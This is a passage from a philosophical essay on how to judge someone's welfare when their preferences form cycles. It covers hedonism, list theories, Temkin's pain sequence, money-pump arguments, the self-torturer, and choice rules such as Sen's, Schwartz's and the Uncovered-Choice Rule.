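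| Apesteguia and Ballester | There is a true ranking, and the person takes the better of two options more often than the worse | Rankings that put them in different orders tie for the lowest cost |
| Nishimura | There is a true ranking, and comparisons that conflict with others are unreliable | A third option conflicts with the comparison |
| Purification | There are underlying preferences, and psychology can identify the mistakes | Nobody can say which of the conflicting choices was a mistake |

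How often this happens depends on the person and the options. Suppose Leo chooses once from every possible menu of Lisbon, the membership, the tickets, the coffee machine and the socks. He always takes Lisbon if he can, and never takes the socks if there is anything else. Otherwise he chooses as in the first table. Apesteguia and Ballester's method ranks all ten pairs of options, because it overrules his choices of the coffee machine over the membership. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks nine, leaving out only that pair. Nishimura's method ranks seven, because it drops all three comparisons in the cycle. A purifier could rank all ten with good evidence that one of those three comparisons was a mistake.

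Random slips would change some of these results a great deal. Suppose Leo makes many choices from each pair and slips once in each. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then not rank any of the options, unless Ruth could identify and exclude the slips. Nishimura's method treats a person as indifferent between two options if they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, so it would rate all five options, including the socks, as equally good. Ruth could avoid this by counting only what Leo chooses most often from each pair. The slips would barely affect Apesteguia and Ballester's method, because each adds so little to the total it minimises.

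Ruth should therefore choose a method according to why she thinks Leo's choices conflict. If he is careless, she has good reason to overrule his rarer choices. If he sees his options differently in different contexts, and neither view is mistaken, it is better to leave the options unranked than to rank them by how often he has been in each context. But she can't always tell carelessness from a real change of view, and when she can't, any complete ranking she makes of his options will depend partly on her guess about why his choices conflict.

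All four methods are as useful to Leo as they are to Ruth. He could write down his own choices, count how many of them each ranking contradicts, or ask whether he misunderstood what the gym offers. With the same evidence and assumptions, he would get the same answers as Ruth.

Unless there is a reason to exclude a choice, Bernheim and Rangel's rule never implies that someone should have chosen something else from the same menu. When Leo can have a smaller reward on Friday or a larger one on Saturday, the rule gives no grounds for criticising him if he takes the smaller one on Friday, or if he commits himself on Thursday to wait.

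## Do accounts of welfare that do not rest on preferences avoid the problem?

Suppose Ruth stops asking what Leo prefers and buys whichever present he will enjoy most. If the gym membership would give him 40 units of pleasure, the concert tickets 60 and the coffee machine 50, she should buy the tickets. Because these amounts are numbers, they can't form a cycle, even if Leo's preferences still do. But Ruth has dropped the premise that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, so she needs a different account of welfare, and it has to supply something like those numbers.

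### Pleasure and the goods on a list

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), discusses the two main alternatives, hedonism and objective-list theories. An objective list might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty as good for people whether or not they want them, and being deceived or losing one's liberty as bad for them.

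A list theorist and a preference theorist can agree that deception is bad for Leo but disagree about why. The preference theorist thinks it is bad for him because he doesn't want to be deceived, while the list theorist thinks its badness explains why he doesn't want it. If Leo stopped minding deception on Tuesdays, the list theorist would say it was still just as bad for him on those days.

Hedonism less clearly makes welfare independent of what people want. Some hedonists think that pleasure is one particular feeling, so the amount of it in Leo's evening does not depend on his preferences. Parfit objects that quenching a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no feeling in common. He thinks they are all pleasures because we want them while we are having them, and that the more we want an experience, the greater the pleasure. He calls this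 theory Preference-Hedonism. As evidence, he points out that people who take certain drugs report the same sensation as before but no longer dislike it, and that we would call such a drug a painkiller.

If Parfit is right, hedonism also depends on preferences, because he writes that one experience is more pleasant than another if the person prefers it. So if Leo preferred the concert to a run, the run to a quiet coffee, and the coffee to the concert, the ranking of his pleasures would be circular. A hedonist can avoid this by measuring how strongly Leo wants each experience while he is having it, rather than asking him to compare them. Parfit takes a similar approach when he imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would be glad of his choice either way, so if we went only by the preferences he had on the night, each evening would be better than the other.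 But if he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *King Lear*, he should stay at home. This works if we can compare how glad he would be on the two evenings, which is easier than comparing a man's desires at thirty with his desires at seventy.

Neither kind of theory is obviously right. A man who knows he could do great mathematics might prefer to count blades of grass, and a list theorist can explain why that seems a waste of his life. But many people doubt that knowledge or beauty is any good to someone who doesn't enjoy it or care whether it continues. Parfit therefore suggests a composite view, which philosophers now call the Hybrid Theory (Heathwood, 2020, *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*). On this view, what is good for people is having things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Leo's ranking of the concert against the gym wouldn't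 matter, but it would still matter whether he wanted to be at the concert once he was there.

### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, propose a way to measure experience numerically. They distinguish between how much weight people give an outcome when they choose and how good or bad the outcome feels. For example, a man with no memory has two toasters, and one of them gives him an electric shock every morning. He never remembers the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, but his mornings go better with the one that doesn't shock him.

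The proposal starts from how each moment feels, which people can report as it happens. To get from moments to whole experiences, they assume three rules:

1. Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant makes no difference to the total.
2. Making a moment feel better never makes the total worse.
3. Replacing part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better.

They prove that, given some technical conditions, an ordering of experiences obeys these rules exactly when it ranks them by

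$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where T is how long the experience lasts, u(t) is how good or bad it feels at time t, and v turns each feeling into an amount. A neutral feeling counts as 0, and v never falls as the feeling improves. It makes no difference when a moment occurs, so this measure has no discounting in it.

The last rule may seem too strong, because whether Leo would rather spend the afternoon reading or walking depends on whether he spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The reply is that how the afternoon feels to him already includes any tiredness from the morning.

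But the rules do not determine v. Suppose a dentist can cause Leo pain of 8 for ten minutes or pain of 4 for thirty. If we multiply each rating by the number of minutes, the totals are 80 and 120, and the shorter treatment is better. If we think pain gets worse faster than the ratings suggest and square them first, the totals are 640 and 480, and the longer treatment is better. Both methods obey all three rules. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin show that we can do without v if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling, but we still have to establish that they do.

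An altruist would also need Leo's 4 to mean the same as Maya's 4. A little evidence suggests that people use similar scales. When patients had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, their ratings of the discomfort correlated at 0.67 with their doctors' ratings. But a patient who groans at very little may also report very high numbers, and the doctor would then agree with him without knowing what he felt.

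Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin offer their measure for cases where we have already decided, on other grounds, that experience is the right standard. They don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. For such cases, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) suggest that measuring experience might avoid some of the anomalies in people's preferences, because people make systematic errors in predicting how they will feel, such as underestimating how much they will get used to a change in their circumstances.

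### More pain by choice

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half of the students did the short trial first, and all of them showed their discomfort throughout both trials by turning a dial from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

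The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, but 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat it. When the experimenters ran the study again without the dial, 24 of 37 students did the same.

People seem to judge an episode by its worst and final moments, and largely ignore its length. For 21 of the students, discomfort fell by at least two points while the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. If we take 8.5 as the worst moment of both trials, the average of the worst and final moments is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement.

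Preferences also depended on whether people had experienced the options or were choosing from descriptions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that in unpublished experiments, people who chose between descriptions of a long and a short episode almost always took the one with less pain. Someone who infers welfare from choices has to explain this conflict, but a hedonist doesn't, because the short trial was better on any version of the formula that gives some weight to the pain in the last 30 seconds.

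It seems that one trial was worse for the students and that memory misled them about which. Most of them said, falsely, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. None mentioned any advantage that would make the extra pain worthwhile. After comparing the lengths of the trials, one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Even Bernheim, who sets a high standard for overruling a choice, could disregard choices like these, because the students misremembered what they were choosing.

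Memories are experiences too, however, and a hedonist has to count them. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before, and these patients judged the whole procedure less unpleasant than the others did. The researchers hoped that this would make people more willing to return for another examination. If it did, and the examination caught a cancer, the extra minute might be well worth the discomfort.

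Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain to improve how patients judge it afterwards, and Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the findings pose no serious ethical dilemma. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that patients who had been through both procedures would usually choose the longer one. They left open which preference should have authority. A hedonist can answer that neither preference has any authority of its own, and that we should add up the pleasure and pain of every moment, including the later ones.

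The cold-water experiment is an easy case for hedonism, since one trial contained the whole of the other. The dentist's two treatments are harder to compare because one is more intense and the other lasts longer. Which is worse depends on v, and we couldn't find v by remembering the treatments more accurately.

### Weighing the goods on a list

An objective-list theorist has a similar difficulty with different goods. Suppose she thinks that only knowledge and friendship matter, and scores three lives that Leo might lead:

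| Life | Knowledge | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

Suppose she also thinks that knowledge should count for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total, but that no figure in this range is more correct than another. At 40 per cent, A scores 5.4 and B scores 5.8. At 60 per cent, A scores 6.6 and B scores 5.2. So she can't say which is better.

She can't call A and B equally good, either. Like A, C scores less than B at 40 per cent and more at 60 per cent, so if this kind of disagreement meant that two lives were equally good, A and C would both be as good as B, and so as good as each other. But A is better than C on both counts. So the gap is in her own judgement rather than in Leo's preferences.

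A list of goods can also produce cycles. If it has three goods and a theorist always favours the life that is better on more of them, she can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, as the students did when choosing between imaginary marriage partners. Fixed weights would prevent this and settle the comparisons the list leaves open, but she would then have to justify giving a good a weight of 52 per cent rather than 51. If she picks a weight because it suits her own way of life, she resembles the helpers in Cologne, who seemed to want strangers to live up to their own ideals.

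Despite these gaps and cycles, the list theorist can make many firm judgements. For example, she can say that A is better for Leo than C, regardless of how he feels about his books and his friends.

### Can "better than" run in a circle?

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that sensible judgements about what is better or worse can form a cycle, even when we consider only pain. In their example, a person who could live for any length of time might suffer any one of a sequence of pains. The first lasts a year and is as bad as torture. Each of the others is a tenth less intense than the one before it but lasts twice as long.

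| Step | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 year |
| 1 | 90 | 2 years |
| 2 | 81 | 4 years |
| 10 | 35 | 1,024 years |
| 20 | 12 | about a million years |
| 44 | 1 | about 18 trillion years |

Most people think two years of pain at intensity 90 would be worse than one year at 100, and four years at 81 worse still. The same seems true each time the duration doubles and the intensity falls by a tenth. If "worse than" is transitive, the pain after 44 such steps is worse than the first. But that last pain is no more intense than a hangnail, and many people think a year of torture is worse than a hangnail, however long it lasts. The 44 steps and this final comparison make a cycle of 45 judgements.

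Temkin thinks this happens because quality sometimes matters more than any quantity. In one of his examples, which Kraut mentions in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, severe psychosis in fifty people would be worse than a slight cold in practically any number of people. The same pattern can therefore arise within one life or across many, and an egoist has as much reason to worry about it as an altruist.

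Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the argument has a gap, like Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Even if a slightly milder pain can always be worse when it lasts long enough, the drops in intensity might keep shrinking. Intensity could fall from 100 to 90, then to 85, then to 82.5, and never get below 80. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* accepts this but treats it as a technical flaw that is easy to repair. The table avoids it by reducing intensity by a tenth each time, so we have to believe that a drop of a full tenth never makes up for the extra years.

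A hedonist who multiplies intensity by duration ranks the pains without a cycle. Each pain is 1.8 times as bad as the one before, so the last is about 170 billion times as bad as the first. He therefore has to accept that the hangnail is worse than the torture. Another formula might give a different result, but any formula that gives each pain a single number must reject at least one of the 45 judgements.

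Heathwood accepts the corresponding conclusion about good lives. Parfit thought that fifty excellent years were better than an endless, drab life with a few small pleasures each day. Heathwood argues that a life twice as long as the excellent one, and about 95 per cent as good in each year, seems better than it. A life twice as long again and slightly less good seems better still, and so on until we reach the drab one. Since he takes "better than" to be transitive, he concludes that the drab life is better than the excellent one if it is long enough.

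Parfit might reply that he would still prefer the excellent life, and that what matters is a person's preference about his life as a whole. Heathwood answers that Parfit would presumably also prefer each life in the sequence to the one before. If these circular preferences determined what is best for him, the drab life would be both better and worse than the excellent one. To explain why the conclusion looks wrong, Heathwood cites the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who noted that people find enormous lengths of time hard to imagine, and Broome, who thinks we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers.

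Broome's other reply is that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl, because "taller" means having more height. If "better" likewise means having more goodness, we can know without examining the pains that they can't form a cycle, so at least one of the 45 judgements is false.

Temkin denies that transitivity follows from the meaning of "better than". It would follow if each pain had an amount of badness that depended only on the pain itself, but he thinks that which factors matter may depend on what we are comparing. Duration decides between neighbouring pains, because their intensity hardly differs, while intensity decides between torture and a hangnail. The car buyer who noticed speed, then safety, then looks had preferences with the same structure. Benbaji (2009) disagrees, and offers an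 interpretation of "better than" on which it remains transitive in such cases.

Even if Broome is right about the word "better", his argument may not help Ruth much. She could stop using the word and ask which of two pains she should spare Leo when she can prevent only one, and her answers could still go round in a circle. Broome's argument also doesn't identify the false judgement. *How to accept the transitivity of better than* proposes thresholds of intensity, which might locate it. Suppose that any pain above 50 is worse than any amount of pain below it. The steps then hold until the intensity drops from 53 to 48, and fail there. This keeps both transitivity and the belief that torture is worse than a hangnail, but it is hard to believe that 64 years at 53 would be worse than a million years at 48.

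*The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) agrees with Temkin that the beliefs conflict, but finds that only one of his examples, which involves infinity, gives a troubling reason to give up transitivity. That seems right about the pain sequence. We have good reason to think something has gone wrong, but little reason to blame transitivity rather than our ability to judge spans of trillions of years.

### Cycles among populations

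Philosophers have found similar cycles when they compare populations. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all of a set of principles that most people find hard to give up. One is that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a smaller population of very happy people. Together, the principles imply that each population in a series is better than the next and that the last is better than the first.

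Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses these results to argue that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single objective that ranks every outcome. Any such ranking would violate one of the principles, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which one while people disagree so much. He recommends leaving some outcomes unranked, or giving the machine probabilities that one outcome is better than another. He admits that a ranking with gaps may not settle what the machine should do, and that waiting, asking a human or choosing at random are all imperfect answers. His theorems also allow a single objective for anyone prepared to give up one of the principles, as Heathwood is in the case of one life.

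Eckersley proves that if n judgements form a cycle, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/n or more of being false. Every transitive ranking contradicts at least one of the judgements, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. In the pain sequence, where n is 45, someone could be almost 98 per cent sure of each judgement, and "better than" could still be transitive. This helps to explain how every step can look right when one of them is wrong.

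### Which inconsistencies remain?

If either theory is true, Ruth can ignore the cycle in Leo's preferences. She can also ignore the fact that he names the gym membership both when she asks what he wants and when she asks what he would reject, unless the way she presents it changes how much he enjoys it or what he gets from it. That change would affect his welfare, so she can take it into account. A hedonist can also settle Leo's change of mind about the gym with the sum that the egoist used.

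Ruth then has to decide how much intensity is worth how much time, or how much friendship is worth how much knowledge. Her answers may be incomplete, and if she trusts her judgement about each pair of options separately, they may even form a cycle. She could ask Leo which trade-offs he would make, but his answers might be as inconsistent as his choice of presents. Leo has to decide on the same trade-offs when he shops for himself.

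## Must a rational agent maximise anything?

Suppose Leo buys the gym membership, but his preferences among the three presents still form a cycle. A shopkeeper who knows this offers him the coffee machine in return for the membership and £1. Leo prefers the machine by more than £1, so he accepts. He also prefers the concert tickets to the machine and the membership to the tickets, so he pays another £1 for each of those exchanges. He now has the membership again but is £3 poorer, and the shopkeeper can repeat the trades.

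Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a similar story about a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract and has made $60 by the time the professor is back on his original contract. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational and, with some further arguments, that a rational person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If he is right, every rational agent maximises something, and people with cyclic preferences have made a mistake, whether they are choosing for themselves or for someone else.

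### Ways out of the pump

Leo could refuse to pay for any exchange. But if he really prefers the tickets to the coffee machine, there should be something he would give up for them, even if only a penny or a few minutes of his time. Gustafsson takes this to be part of preferring one thing to another.

A better reply is that Leo can look ahead. Suppose he knows that the shopkeeper will offer the coffee machine, then the tickets, then the membership. Once he had the tickets, he would pay to get the membership back, so taking the tickets would leave him with the membership and £3 less than he started with. He would rather keep the coffee machine, so he pays £1 for it, turns down the tickets, and ends up with something he prefers to what he had.

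Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump. He also thinks that Leo must know all the offers in advance for the test to be fair, because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more than they do. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, had already tried to design a pump that works on people who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the shopkeeper makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as Leo accepts one:

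| Offer | If Leo accepts | If Leo refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He pays £1 and keeps the membership | He gets offer 2 |
| 2 | He exchanges the membership for the tickets | He gets offer 3 |
| 3 | He exchanges the membership for the coffee machine | He keeps the membership and pays nothing |

If the shopkeeper got as far as offering the coffee machine, Leo would take it. So if she offered the tickets, he would be choosing between the tickets and the coffee machine, and he would take the tickets. When she asks for £1, he is therefore choosing between the membership at that price and the tickets. He prefers the membership, so he pays £1 for something he could have kept for nothing by refusing three times.

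Some other pumps work only if Leo trusts himself to choose sensibly after making a mistake, when he may have little reason to. Gustafsson's version avoids this problem. If Leo could reach offer 3 without a mistake, he would take the coffee machine there. But he prefers the tickets, so refusing them earlier would have been a mistake, which means he can't reach offer 3 without one. By the same reasoning, he can't reach offer 2 without a mistake either, so his only rational choice is to pay £1.

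Leo might refuse to pay because, if he could choose from everything on the list, he would never pay for a membership he could have free. But the shopkeeper would then offer him the tickets and he would take them, although he would rather have the membership, even for the extra £1.

Leo could do better by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that when the shopkeeper offers the coffee machine, Leo will prefer it to the membership, and that it is irrational to act against a preference that already takes account of everything you care about. The plan may have saved Leo £1, but by then he has nothing more to save by following it. If making the plan stops him wanting the machine, he avoids the loss only by giving up his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson also considers someone who cares about sticking to plans for its own sake, and replies that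 having once decided to do something is no reason to do it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses money pumps in an essay on why people should bother to make their values systematic. He doesn't accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment when you would later prefer to break it. This seems right, at least in Leo's case. Whatever Leo ends up with, he prefers something else on the list, so he can't avoid going against one of his preferences. It is unclear why he should always follow the preference that applies to the last offer, when following it costs him £1.

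A plan is less useful if Leo doesn't know what the shopkeeper will offer. He might then trade in a circle and lose some money without a chance to prevent it. But such cases don't show that Leo is irrational, because Gustafsson's own test of a fair pump excludes them.

### A proof of irrationality or a warning about money?

Gustafsson argues that if someone's preferences would force him to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. On this view, Leo's preferences are irrational even if nobody ever exploits them. Gustafsson does not claim that Leo is likely to meet this shopkeeper, or that consistent preferences are useful. One could reply that a way of choosing can be reasonable in a person's actual life even if it would ruin him in some other life.

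The argument is fairly weak as a practical warning. Carlsmith suspects that people rarely end up exactly where they started but with less money, and that someone who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking or go for a jog than to make their preferences consistent.

Carlsmith also argues that becoming consistent means giving something up. Whichever item Leo settles on, he prefers another: the coffee machine to the membership, the tickets to the coffee machine, and the membership to the tickets. To escape the circle, Carlsmith writes, "some part of you needs to die, change, reform". Leo can probably give up a preference about coffee machines without losing much. But when someone's circle consists of judgements about which lives are worth living, losing £3 may be better than giving up any of them.

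It is also hard to explain what Leo would gain. We can't say he would get more utility, because his preferences don't give him a utility function. He would have more money, which is useful for getting what you want. But his preferences among the three things go in a circle, so there is no settled answer to which of them he should use the money to get.

Katja Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Leo loses £3 going round the circle, but he also makes three exchanges he regards as improvements, and it isn't clear why he should change because of the loss and ignore the improvements. Or suppose he thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. If he buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1 ten times, his $20 becomes $10, though he regards every exchange as even. If his valuations imply that $10 is as good as $20, it isn't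 clear how he could use them to decide that becoming consistent would be better.

Leo prefers having the membership to having it and being £3 poorer, and never the reverse. His three exchanges add up to an improvement only if his preferences are transitive, and they aren't. So by his own standards he has lost £3, which gives him a reason to stay out of the shop, or to make a plan and keep to it. This isn't yet a reason to change his preferences, and he still wouldn't know which to change.

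Another argument for transitivity doesn't depend on losing money. In an example from Carlsmith, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One ticket wins him apples if a coin lands heads and pears if it lands tails. Another wins him oranges if it lands heads and grapes if it lands tails. He prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so he should want the first ticket. But he also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so if all that matters is how likely he is to get each fruit, he should want the second. He therefore prefers each ticket to the other. Carlsmith expects many such problems for anyone who tries to apply intransitive preferences to all their decisions, though he accepts that a person might shrug and pick either ticket.

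An altruist can have these problems even if her own preferences are consistent. If Ruth always exchanges Leo's present for one he prefers, the shopkeeper can charge her for the same three exchanges. Foresight or a plan would protect her just as it would protect him.

### The self-torturer

Someone can also reach a bad result by reasonable steps when nobody is cheating them. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Quinn imagined a person wearing a device that gives a constant electric shock. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the wearer gets $100,000 each time she turns the device up by one setting. She can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, and she can never turn the device down again. Each increase looks like an excellent bargain, but if she accepts them all, she will be in unbearable pain and would gladly give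 back all the money, and more, to return to the start.

The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle, because she prefers each setting, with its extra money, to the one before, but prefers the first setting to the last. Such preferences seem ordinary. Quinn writes, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), that most of us are like her in some way. One more bite of food won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will. Puffs of smoke and idle moments may add up in the same way.

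Perhaps some of her bargains are bad even though they don't feel bad. Suppose there are 1,000 increases, the money from each is worth 1 to her, and the pain at the end is as bad as losing 5,000. If we can divide that pain among the increases, the average increase harms her by 5 and benefits her by 1, so she must lose by accepting at least some of them.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that she could detect the extra pain by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing how each one feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. She can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but she has evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more. At some point the extra money won't make up for the extra pain.

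Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not how she would describe the same shock at other times. They also point out that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution would not help a smoker if every cigarette carried the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, someone who smoked 20 cigarettes a day for 30 years would smoke 219,000 and have about an 89 per cent chance of getting cancer. Yet the smoker faces the same choice every time, so there is no point at which the next cigarette stops being worth the risk.

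If she judges gambles by their average value, she can't think that each cigarette is worth smoking but that all of them together are not. Let g be the pleasure of a cigarette, p its chance of causing cancer, and L how bad cancer would be. Each cigarette is worth smoking if g > pL. The chance that n cigarettes cause cancer is never more than np, so it follows that

$$ng > npL \geq \big(1-(1-p)^n\big)L,$$

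and the pleasure of all n outweighs their risk. A smoker who rejects this conclusion has to think again about the single cigarette, or stop judging gambles by their averages.

Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Leo made the same kind of plan in the shop, and Gustafsson's objection applies again. If she planned to stop at setting 300, she will prefer 301 when she gets there. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) examines the idea that she should revise her earlier intentions only under certain conditions, and finds this answer incomplete.

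Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer has a "vague project", one that no particular moment completes. Her project is to stay reasonably free of pain. No single increase in pain ruins it, but she must stop somewhere to achieve it, and they think ordinary reasoning about means and ends explains why. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that vague projects justify a radical change in decision theory, and argues that they can't if they are only examples of the ancient sorites puzzle. In that puzzle, taking one grain from a heap of sand never stops it being a heap, so we seem to be able to remove every grain and still have a heap.

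The philosophers disagree about why the self-torturer should stop, but it is hard to deny that she should. She doesn't need to find the best setting. If 200, 300 and 400 would all leave her rich and comfortable, she can choose any of them, as long as she then resists the argument for one more step. If Ruth controlled the dial for Leo, she could choose a setting for him in the same way.

### Can anything count as maximising?

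The money pump may be too strict a test for Leo, but we can also make it far too easy for him to count as a maximiser. Carlsmith mentions that any series of trades maximises something if we are free to assign values to whole histories of the world. If we give a score of 1 to the history in which Leo goes round the circle and loses £3, and 0 to every other history, Leo gets the highest possible score. A falling stone would also get the highest possible score if we gave a score of 1 to falling.

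If we put no limits on how we describe the options, a rational agent does maximise something, but only because everything does. Such a maximand also can't help Ruth decide which present is best for Leo, because she can write down his scores only when she knows what he does.

With no limits, Leo could also avoid every charge of irrationality. He could say that he prefers the membership at an extra £1 to the tickets, but not when he could have kept the membership for nothing. He would then refuse to pay the shopkeeper. Gustafsson objects that no series of choices could then be irrational, because we could always find some difference between the options to explain the choices.

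Broome answers that we should treat two options as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This excuses Erna, the polite guest, because good manners are worth caring about, but it does not excuse the shopper who is swayed by the label on the mince.

Gustafsson uses a similar principle. He imagines someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because refusing a climb would be cowardly. This person can reasonably treat staying at home after refusing a climb as a different option from staying at home without having refused one, so these preferences don't form a cycle. They would form a cycle if the person also preferred mountaineering to staying at home without having refused a climb.

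Gustafsson thinks that Leo has no such excuse for refusing to pay the shopkeeper. Leo can foresee that if he doesn't pay, he will exchange the membership for the tickets, so he has no rational way to keep the membership without paying. Gustafsson thinks it makes no sense to mind losing an opportunity that he could never have used. This is less obvious than the case of the mince. Many people hate being cheated, even when the alternative would leave them worse off, and it would take some argument to show that they are irrational.

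A drawback of Broome's answer is therefore that we can't tell whether someone is consistent without deciding what is worth caring about. For example, people who take a certain $500,000 over a gamble, but take the riskier of two long shots, seem to make conflicting choices. Yet someone who turns down a certain $500,000 and gets nothing may be far more disappointed than someone who loses a long shot. If that disappointment is worth caring about, getting nothing is worse in the first case than in the second, and the choices may not conflict.

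Carlsmith describes a case in which someone seems to act reasonably even though she pays to end up where she started. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child, but she would rather have no child than pay for an expensive operation to make the child very happy. If she had a moderately happy child and the operation was available, however, she would be obliged to pay for it. Believing that there is no such operation, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that there is one and, thinking it is too late to avoid having the child, pays to sign up for the operation. Finally, she learns that the pregnancy hasn't begun and pays to prevent it.

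We can remove the circle in these preferences by treating failing to help a child as different from being unable to help. That difference seems worth caring about, but Carlsmith worries that defenders of transitivity will redescribe options whenever it suits them. Broome's answer limits this only if we can agree which differences matter before we know which ones would make the preferences consistent.

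### Choosing without a maximand

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that people can choose sensibly without finding a best option, as long as they prefer none of the others to the one they take. Sen calls this maximising, but it doesn't require a quantity to maximise or even a complete ranking. Suppose Leo can't compare the membership with the tickets but prefers both to a pair of socks. He may take the membership or the tickets, and Ruth may buy him either.

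Sen's rule can lead to a loss if people apply it carelessly. Suppose Leo can't compare an apple with an orange, and still couldn't if the apple cost a penny more. He could trade an apple for an orange, then trade the orange and a penny for an apple. He never takes anything he likes less than what he gives up, but he loses a penny. Gustafsson thinks this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since Leo might just as well keep the orange. But Gustafsson has another money pump, which he thinks shows that such gaps in preferences are irrational.

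That pump fails if Leo keeps to his plans whenever he doesn't prefer to break them. Gustafsson replies that breaking a plan in these circumstances isn't irrational. That may be true, but keeping it doesn't seem irrational either. So someone with gaps in his preferences can protect himself more easily than someone with a cycle, because he never has to choose something he likes less.

When Leo's preferences form a cycle, Sen's rule allows him nothing, since he always prefers something else. In 1972 Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule that does allow him to choose. We look for the smallest groups of options such that he prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it, and Leo may take any member of such a group. If he prefers a to b, b to c, c to a, and all three to d, he may take a, b or c, but not d. No smaller group than {a, b, c} qualifies. For example, {a, b} fails because he prefers c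 to a.

For Leo and Ruth, this rules out the socks and allows any of the other three presents, without either of them having to break the cycle first. But the rule is sometimes too permissive. Suppose we add the option of paying £1 extra for the membership. Leo prefers even this to the tickets, so we have to include it in the group, and Schwartz's rule then allows him to pay for something he could have free.

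Gustafsson discusses a stricter rule, which he calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It excludes an option if there is another that Leo prefers both to it and to everything he would prefer it to. He prefers the free membership to the membership at £1 extra. He would choose the more expensive membership over the tickets, but he would choose the free one over them too. So he shouldn't pay the extra £1. The three rules allow him these choices:

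| Leo's options | Sen | Schwartz | Uncovered choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership and tickets, which he can't compare, and socks, which he likes less | Membership or tickets | Membership or tickets | Membership or tickets |
| The three presents in his cycle, and socks, which he likes less | None | Any of the three presents | Any of the three presents |
| The three presents in his cycle, and the membership at £1 extra | None | All four | Any of the three presents at the normal price |

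The difference matters more in the self-torturer's case. Every setting of her device belongs to one large cycle, so Schwartz's rule would allow her to choose unbearable pain, as it would in Temkin's sequence of pains. But the Uncovered-Choice Rule can exclude the highest setting, because she prefers it only to settings nearly as painful, and she prefers the start both to those settings and to the highest one.

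Even with this rule, an agent needs a plan. When the self-torturer has only one increase left, she can no longer go back to the start, and the rule allows her to take the last $100,000. Leo has the same problem if the shopkeeper offers him the presents one after another. Both need to apply the rule to all the possible results at the beginning, then stick to what they chose. Ruth can use it in the same way for Leo.

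### Giving people more opportunities

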